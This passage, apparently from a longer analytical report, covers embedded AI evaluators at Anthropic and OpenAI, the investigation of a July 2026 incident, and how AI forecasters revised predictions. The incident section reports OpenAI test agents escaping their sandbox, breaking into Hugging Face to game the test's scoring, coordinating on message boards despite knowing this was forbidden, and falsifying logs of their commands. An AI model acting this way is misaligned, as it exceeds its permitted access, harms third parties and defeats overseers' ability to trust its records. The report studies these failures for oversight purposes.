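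Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September, then reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

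OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls. That is about ten times the 12 days between Apollo's first look at Opus 4.6 and the model's release. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers.

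Critics replied that this was much less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who has seen something worrying may keep quiet. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

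The rules on publication are a more even compromise. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's account of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

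Working inside a company could also make evaluators less independent. Both developers choose who assesses them, and Accenture has a separate business promoting Anthropic's products to other companies. METR has disclosed that it depends on developers for free computing and access to unreleased models, and that some of its staff have close friends or partners at AI companies. Months of sharing an office could strengthen such ties. But an evaluator with four days and limited access also depends on the developer's goodwill, and sees much less. METR and Apollo have said they will publish their terms of access, which would let readers judge how far to trust the findings.

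Apollo's four months at OpenAI would last until about March 2027, so in December 2026 it was still too early to compare the results with those of short tests.

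## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and its investigation

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, hundreds of AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack, before evaluators began their longer stays at AI companies.

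An *agent* here is one running copy of a model with its own task, so thousands of agents can run on the same model. Experts at both companies had to explain an unprecedented event quickly. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, which promised a technical report but gave no date.

### Six weeks of corrections

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face followed with a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. skybrian's forum post, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, appears to quote the original wording, while Schneier (2026) quotes a corrected version in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Dubach dates the corrections to 30 July in *The OpenAI–Hugging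 Face Incident in Plain English*.

Two longer reports came out on 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

| Date and source | Claim | Later account | Kind of change |
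|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July, Hugging Face | An AI system attacked, but the model behind it is unknown | OpenAI's models did it (21 July) | Gap filled |
| 16 July, Hugging Face | The effect on customers is still unclear | The agents read five customer datasets and some search records (27 July) | Gap filled |
| 21 July, OpenAI | One of the models was a "pre-release model" | It was a research prototype never meant for release (28 July) | Misleading wording |
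| 21 July, OpenAI | The models wanted the test's solutions | They mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored (26 August) | Partly wrong |
| 27 July, Hugging Face | The five datasets held the test's solutions | Their names and files suggest a connection to the test (30 July) | Overstatement |
| 27 July, Hugging Face | The agents used an outside system on another provider's infrastructure | A customer of that provider ran the system, and the test's makers had no part in it (30 July) | Unclear wording |
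| 27 July, Hugging Face | One agent carried out the attack | About 700 agents took part (26 August) | Error |

On 16 July Hugging Face said it did not know whose model had attacked it or whether customers had been harmed. Those statements were incomplete but correct. Most of the mistakes came in the later, more detailed accounts, which contained more claims that could turn out to be wrong.

The claim that a single agent carried out the attack was the clearest error. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own records and from logs on an outside system that the agents used as a base. Hundreds of agents working through one base may well have looked like one attacker, and the messages that would have shown there were many were on OpenAI's servers. Even the best possible judge might not have worked out from Hugging Face's records that there were 700 agents, but could have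 avoided the error by leaving the number open.

Some reports also confused agents with models. The Axios headline *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentioned one model, although OpenAI had announced a combination of models that day. In August OpenAI confirmed that there were two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the research prototype. The reported number of models therefore hardly changed after 21 July, while the reported number of agents rose from one to about 700. The website breached.company later admitted that it had also described a single agent.

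The revised account of the motive is less certain. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The model found that 97 showed interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. Scoring was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. But the investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's explanation in July therefore had some basis but was too narrow.

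Hugging Face corrected its account of the datasets and third parties within three days. Dubach argues that such changes would be a failure of public reporting only if they were made silently. Publishing details early also lets outsiders correct them. OpenAI had less to correct partly because it had disclosed less. On 29 July Fortune contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points that OpenAI had added to its statement.

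### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own models

The most important early claim, that OpenAI's models were responsible, held up. OpenAI's technical report describes how the company reached this conclusion. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises an earlier OpenAI timeline that puts this on 16 July.) On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to investigate what its agents were doing on its own systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

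Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, and the same outside account that the agents had used for storage. Each company had collected its evidence separately, so the match was real corroboration, unlike the overlapping reports about Iraq's mobile weapons plants, and OpenAI could reach a reliable conclusion within a day.

OpenAI had been much slower to notice the attack itself. In its statement of 21 July, it credited its security team with discovering the unusual activity, but the August report shows that the alert concerned separate activity inside OpenAI and came six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion.

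OpenAI staff had also seen earlier warning signs. In late May a team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents in the same hacking test that were again using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July staff investigating a crashed server found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents found another way out, and the events that led to the attack began the next day.

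Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so outsiders cannot judge how alarming the one in June should have seemed. The case for a longer pause was much stronger on 5 July, when staff knew that agents had taken over a server. OpenAI failed to track the changing risk. Staff repaired the server but did not stop agents from looking for other ways out. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the message board's significance at the time.

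### Three visits, three sets of evidence

On 29 July Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about what the agents did and why. They expected to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice, so they judged the same events three times in less than three weeks. They worked mainly from transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and from a copy of the message board.

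| | 29–31 July | 5–6 August | 15–16 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 80, then about 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| Message-board entries | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Share of relevant activity in the transcripts | Unknown | A minority | A little over 90% |
| Did the agents know the attack was off limits? | Yes, in a small sample | Yes, with more detail | Yes |
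| How sophisticated was their coordination? | Unclear | Still very unclear | Hundreds of agents worked on joint projects |
| Did they falsify records of their actions? | Not noticed | Not noticed | Yes, in at least 96 transcripts |

After the first visit, the investigators told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions. They had received the full copy of the message board only late on the last day and did not know how much was missing from the transcripts. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but offered to continue without it if the report could state the limitations. OpenAI chose to continue because gathering everything would have taken much longer.

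On the second visit, the investigators found that much was missing. They took 100 messages at random from the board, and 15 were about the attack. They could trace only 3 of these to an agent in their transcripts. With only 15 messages, the true share could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. A more thorough search by OpenAI later traced 6 of the same 15. OpenAI also checked about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The investigators think the true share was slightly higher, because even this search missed some matches.

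OpenAI had picked the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen this way can show how agents attacked Hugging Face but poorly represent what else the agents were doing. For the third visit, OpenAI gave the investigators nearly every transcript that mentioned the message board. The investigators took another random sample of 100 messages, traced 99 to an agent in the set, and concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts themselves contained a little over 90% of that activity because many had short gaps.

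With the fuller data, the investigators could follow a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it. They discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was part of the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They also found that some agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. All the cases they found were small, easily spotted tests, but the transcripts were their main evidence, and on the first two visits they had not known that agents could alter them.

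The investigators' account of the visits mentions no major conclusion that was later reversed. More evidence mostly added findings and made existing ones more certain. It was already apparent from a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts that agents knew they were breaking the rules, and the later quotations support this, but none of the 12 systematic searches of the full set was designed specifically to retest it. The earlier drafts are also still private, so outsiders have to rely on the investigators' own summary of what changed.

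The three visits do not isolate the effect of time, because each lasted about two days while the amount of data grew. OpenAI also let the investigators' AI tools run ten times as fast on the third visit as on the first. Much of the investigators' early uncertainty was unavoidable given their evidence, and they avoided overconfidence by admitting what they did not know. If they had published after the second visit, their report would probably have been right about the agents' attitude to the rules but missed the falsified records.

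### Using AI to read the evidence

No team of three could have read all this material. AI models process text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and many of the transcripts contained several million tokens. If the average was 2 million, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly 2 billion words. One person reading eight hours a day would need about 65 working years to read them. At the speed OpenAI allowed on the third visit, a model could in principle go through all of the transcripts once in seven minutes.

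The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Hugging Face had also used AI in July to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimated that this took hours instead of days. Safeguards against hackers can also slow down the people investigating a hack. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack code, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. The investigators at OpenAI had similar trouble until the company gave them a version without those filters.

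AI made reading so fast that checking the AI's work became the main bottleneck. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, often hard to understand and with the most important findings buried. Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand but had to trust much of the rest. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent that had used stolen access to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

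People can more easily check what an AI analyst reports than what it overlooks. When the investigators searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, the AI returned ten cases, few enough to review by hand, of which only three to six were genuine. But an early search for deception missed all the falsified records, and a later search designed to find them still missed several.

Random checks would help, but they would have to be large. If investigators read 30 randomly chosen transcripts that the AI had passed as clean and found nothing wrong, as many as 10% of all the transcripts it passed could still contain the behaviour, which would be over 100 in a set of this size. Even 30 transcripts would have been far too much to read in six days.

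The investigators could check some of the AI's work much better. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so AI analysts helped build a method for estimating the times. The investigators tested it on about 139,000 moments whose true time they knew. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes, although errors could be much larger where known times were scarce. The investigators had no known answers for checking claims about the agents' motives, so the timeline of the attack is more reliable than the explanation for the attack.

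Wijk and colleagues also warn that they could not rule out deliberate deception by their AI analysts. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that was judging the evidence. The investigators did not notice it lying but were not confident that they would have. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. An unrelated model running on OpenAI's computers, as GLM-5.2 did on Hugging Face's, would have given a more independent check without sending confidential data elsewhere.

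### Six days and seven questions

The investigation's short visits and narrow scope are open to criticism. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well the company had responded. At OpenAI's request, the investigators added a question about whether the hacking test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, because the test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way, but it also directed attention away from the company's decisions.

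OpenAI had a strong interest in the answers. On 3 August Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting the company under American computer crime law. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from over 100 in the private report. The investigators could not question the research prototype that powered about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

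The investigators address several of these concerns in their report. They took no payment apart from the free computing, and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They argue that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, and OpenAI did give them much more data when they showed that the first sets were incomplete. But they admit that they worried companies might stop inviting outside investigators, and that this worry affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

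This is a good answer to the suspicion that OpenAI dictated the findings, but it does not make up for the questions that nobody outside the company examined, especially why staff allowed testing to resume on 7 July. OpenAI's report covers the earlier warnings, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check it. The accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face, the investigators and the maker of the server software are only partly independent, although Breached.company describes them as four independent accounts that corroborate one another. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction and supplied the investigators' data.

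### Preliminary and final reports

Air-accident investigators deal with a similar demand for quick answers by reporting the facts before the causes. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, they should send out a preliminary report with the facts established so far within 30 days of a serious accident. The final report, which covers the causes, should follow within a year if possible. If it takes longer, the investigators should issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

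Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators published their first report a month later. The wreckage showed that the aircraft had hit the water belly first and had not broken up in the air. Automatic messages from the aircraft also showed that its speed readings had been inconsistent. But the investigators could not yet explain the crash, because the flight recorders were still on the seabed. Search teams found the recorders in 2011. In their final report, published in July 2012, the investigators concluded that ice had blocked the speed sensors and that the pilots had then put the aircraft into a stall without recognising it.

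The accounts of the Hugging Face attack did not separate facts from causes in this way. OpenAI gave a motive on 21 July, one day after it connected its models to the attack. It had good evidence for which models were involved and which company they attacked, and it could have published that and left the motive open. The reports of 26 August came only 44 days after the attack ended, when air investigators would normally have published little more than preliminary facts. Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary, but nobody is required to produce a final version.

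Air investigators also have legal powers to collect evidence. In the United States, airlines and manufacturers contribute facts and expertise to an official investigation but do not take part in its analysis or write its report. The investigators at OpenAI depended on the company for every transcript.

A year would be a long time to wait for lessons about AI, because companies may release several new models in the meantime. But air investigators can recommend urgent safety measures at any stage of an investigation, without waiting for the final report or knowing the full cause of the accident.

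## Forecasts of AI progress when capabilities jump

Unlike the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who had to explain what AI systems had already done, forecasters have to judge what such systems will be able to do next. A single new model sometimes achieves what many people expected to take years. Forecasters usually have weeks to answer, so their main difficulty, as in economics, is keeping up with change. When a company launches a model, however, they may also feel pressure to react before anyone has verified the company's claims.

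Many AI forecasts concern *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems that researchers use to score models. Researchers can often check these forecasts within a year or two. Nobody can yet check forecasts of when AI will replace programmers, but we can study how forecasters revise them.

### Progress that forecasters thought unlikely

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, held a tournament for 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. These included questions about four AI benchmarks, and both groups had given low probabilities to the actual results.

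| What AI achieved | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

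If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four happening. But one general improvement in language models could produce all of them, just as one financial crisis caused 40 recessions in 2009. The chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so the forecasts imply at most 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. That is still evidence that both groups underestimated progress, but much weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

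The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

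The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

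A reader's comment below the institute's post makes the jump look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a margin of error from about 15% to 58%. The forecast was still too low, because the question was about the recorded score, but the models' underlying ability may have improved less than the score suggests.

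The panel also forecast METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 hours from the superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the longest horizon had risen by more than four fifths of the increase that the experts expected by the end of the year.

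Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos since February, and the company had announced it two weeks before the survey opened. The published figure jumped in those 18 days because METR's measurement came later, not because the model had improved. A forecaster who knew about Mythos therefore had reason to expect a rise soon.

The median expert gave an 80% horizon of eight hours a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If the horizon doubles every four months, as some forecasters estimated that spring, it would go from 3.1 hours to eight in less than six months. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but their forecast implies a severe one.

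Even forecasters who expect rapid progress can be too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses a forecast that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but a month later the forecaster already considered 24 hours too low.

### Progress that was slower than forecast

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of programmers in early 2027 and then rapidly improves itself. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress by the end of 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

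The average pace of about 65% combines very different results. The scenario predicted that a model would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, but the best score was 74.5%. The leading company's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Weighting predictions equally, instead of categories, raises the average to about 75%.

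The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model that matched the scenario's dates. It was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the group's published graph, because the graph contained an error. The run is a better test of the model, but the published curve is the fairer test of what the group told the public, because it was the only one of the two forecasts that a reader in 2025 could have seen.

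The authors also graded their own work, although they published their calculations. In August 2026 they raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, after dropping some old predictions and changing how they measured others. Part of the increase may therefore come from these changes.

*AI 2027* described a course of events its authors considered plausible, but when they published it, Kokotajlo's median date for human-level AI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Progress could therefore fall behind the scenario without being slower than they expected. Other people made bolder predictions for 2025 that failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one commentator who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems that year.

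### A survey interrupted by a jump

The research group AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

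| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting figure in the survey | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
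| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annual rate of revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, the forecasters' 80% ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average. The British experts who forecast the pandemic in April 2020 did far worse. However, only about a third of those who answered each benchmark question gave a usable range, and they may have been more careful than the rest. They were also forecasting one year ahead, which is easier than forecasting three years ahead, as forecasters did in 2022.

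Some of the largest errors came partly from poor starting figures. The survey gave the best Cybench score as 35% because its organisers did not know that an American government institute had already measured 45%. Forecasters added 27 points to the survey's figure, and adding the same 27 points to 45% would have halved their error. The survey's revenue figure was also out of date. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The old figure accounts for about 40% of the error in the revenue forecast, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for the rest.

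The later starting figure for SWE-bench, OpenAI's 71.7%, was too high. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), it was the best of five attempts per problem, whereas the survey would count only single attempts. Some forecasters reasoned from that figure, and the median forecast was 7 points too high.

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. In December, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the reported best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI describes the median forecast as about 30% too low before the announcement and 10% too high after it. These must be percentage points, since o3's score had already passed the earlier median. The median forecast for the end of 2025 therefore rose from roughly 10% to roughly 50%, and the actual result was 40.7%.

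The later forecasts were much more accurate, but the forecasters knew about o3, which nobody outside a small circle could have known about in November. Much of the earlier error was therefore unavoidable, and the improvement does not show that people reason better during a jump. The later forecasts were 10 points too high, which looks like overreaction, and Epoch AI's analyst admits to the same mistake. The error could also come from relying on OpenAI's unverified score for o3. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3's best score was 18.7%, about three quarters of what OpenAI had reported. If forecasters expected later scores on OpenAI's measure, their 50% would correspond to about 38% on Epoch AI's, slightly below the actual result.

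This survey comes closest of these records to comparing forecasts made during a jump with those made in a quieter period, but the comparison is weak. It covers one jump, the respondents before and after were mostly different people, and the change in knowledge can't be separated from the change in judgement. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) gathers dates given by many well-known forecasters, but it groups them at only four points in time, so the weeks after a launch can't be separated from ordinary weeks. A proper comparison would follow the same people through months with and without major releases and score their answers to similar questions.

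### Claims on launch day

Forecasters who react to a launch usually have only the developer's own numbers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best model at the time. Many reports put R1's training cost at less than $6 million. On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

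The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model from which the company built R1. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million. The report stated that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the price of buying the chips. It may well have been accurate, but many readers misunderstood what it covered. Checking would have taken them a few minutes, because the report had been public for a month.

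A new model can have two correct scores on the same test, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. The test measures whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, which people can do without special training. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. On 3 September, the foundation gave Astra 62.7% in its standard set-up, which treats all models alike, and 99.9% in a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory.

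The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other models, while the higher one shows what OpenAI's full system can do. A forecast that no model would pass 90% in 2026 would be correct by the lower score but not by the higher one. Forecasters who saw only the headline "99.9%" could also credit the model with gains that came from a better set-up. Both scores were far above March's, so either one shows a jump, though the size differs.

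### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records how Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their median dates for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all mental work. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half they reported in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
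|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date, partly because progress seemed slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland did so mainly because he and his colleagues corrected their forecasting model and then built a new one.

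In spring 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland changed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their dates for an *automated coder*, defined as AI so good at software that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in METR's time horizons, results for new models and the rapid spread of coding agents. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three working years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

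By a simple calculation, the faster doubling mattered more than the lower requirement. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so going from 1.5 hours to three working years takes 12 doublings. At 5.5 months each, that is 66 months, and at 4 months each it is 48, or 18 months less. Lowering the requirement to one working year cuts another 6 months, to 42. Kokotajlo's own model gives earlier dates because it assumes that growth will speed up.

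Opus 4.6 therefore influenced the forecast twice, by extending the trend and by lowering the requirement. This is reasonable if the model impressed Kokotajlo in ways that the time horizon doesn't measure. But if he made both changes because of the same good performance on long tasks, he counted that evidence twice.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the date for the first "weakly general AI" moved later over the same period, reaching August 2028 by July 2026. The site publishes the median of about 1,800 people's answers, so there is no single reason for the change. But the question is very different, because it requires one system to pass a conversation test, solve language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game from limited play. Better coding agents do little to bring that about, and companies have few reasons to build and test a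 system for this combination.

A forecast date can also move later just because time passes. Suppose an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each month. After a year without it, the median date should be a year later, even if nobody has learned anything else. The drift on Metaculus is therefore compatible with good tracking, and it does not contradict Kokotajlo and Lifland's move in the other direction.

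Other experts hardly changed their views. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel may have underreacted, or nine months of better benchmark scores may be weak evidence about AI's effect by 2040.

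Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss the same evidence with each other, yet their forecasts of when the automated coder will arrive remain about two years apart. The AI Futures Project attributes much of this gap to intuition, since Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents will lead to the automated coder sooner. Neither has had the repeated practice with quick feedback that would make such an intuition trustworthy.

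### When the measurements change

METR was changing how it measured the time horizon, which had driven much of the spring revision. In January 2026, it introduced a new set of tasks, which produced a faster trend than the old set. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave their switch to the new trend as the first reason for moving their forecasts earlier. In March, METR corrected an assumption in its calculations, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

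A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, or about six weeks at the pace of that spring. It matters more if it affects only the latest part of the trend. Suppose horizons had seemed to grow eightfold in a year, or double every 4 months. If the correction cuts the latest value by 20%, the growth is only 6.4-fold and the doubling time is 4.5 months. Ten more doublings would then take 45 months instead of 40.

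By May, the best models had reached the limit of METR's test. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours at a 50% success rate. In June it published several values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust. Like economists in a crisis, AI forecasters therefore had noisier data when the world may have been changing faster.

Other measures changed too. OSWorld's organisers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year the survey covered. The survey had also asked whether OpenAI would rate one of its models a "high" risk for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that nobody could now settle the question, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. The median forecaster had given this a 30% chance, so the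 forecast looks poor only if the question counts as a yes.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, one based on companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes that the extra speed beyond normal doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, which is an extra speed of 1. He thinks this extra speed doubles every 5 months and must reach 19, when programmers would be 20 times as fast. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

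The starting figure is very uncertain.

| Present speed of programmers with AI | Source | Months to reach 20 times | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Low end of METR's study | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

METR thinks its figure is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many programmers now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task takes. Anthropic's staff, however, may overestimate how much their own product helps them.

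All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the numbers for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Because the methods share this possible source of error, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, as was the agreement between the reports on Iraq's mobile plants.

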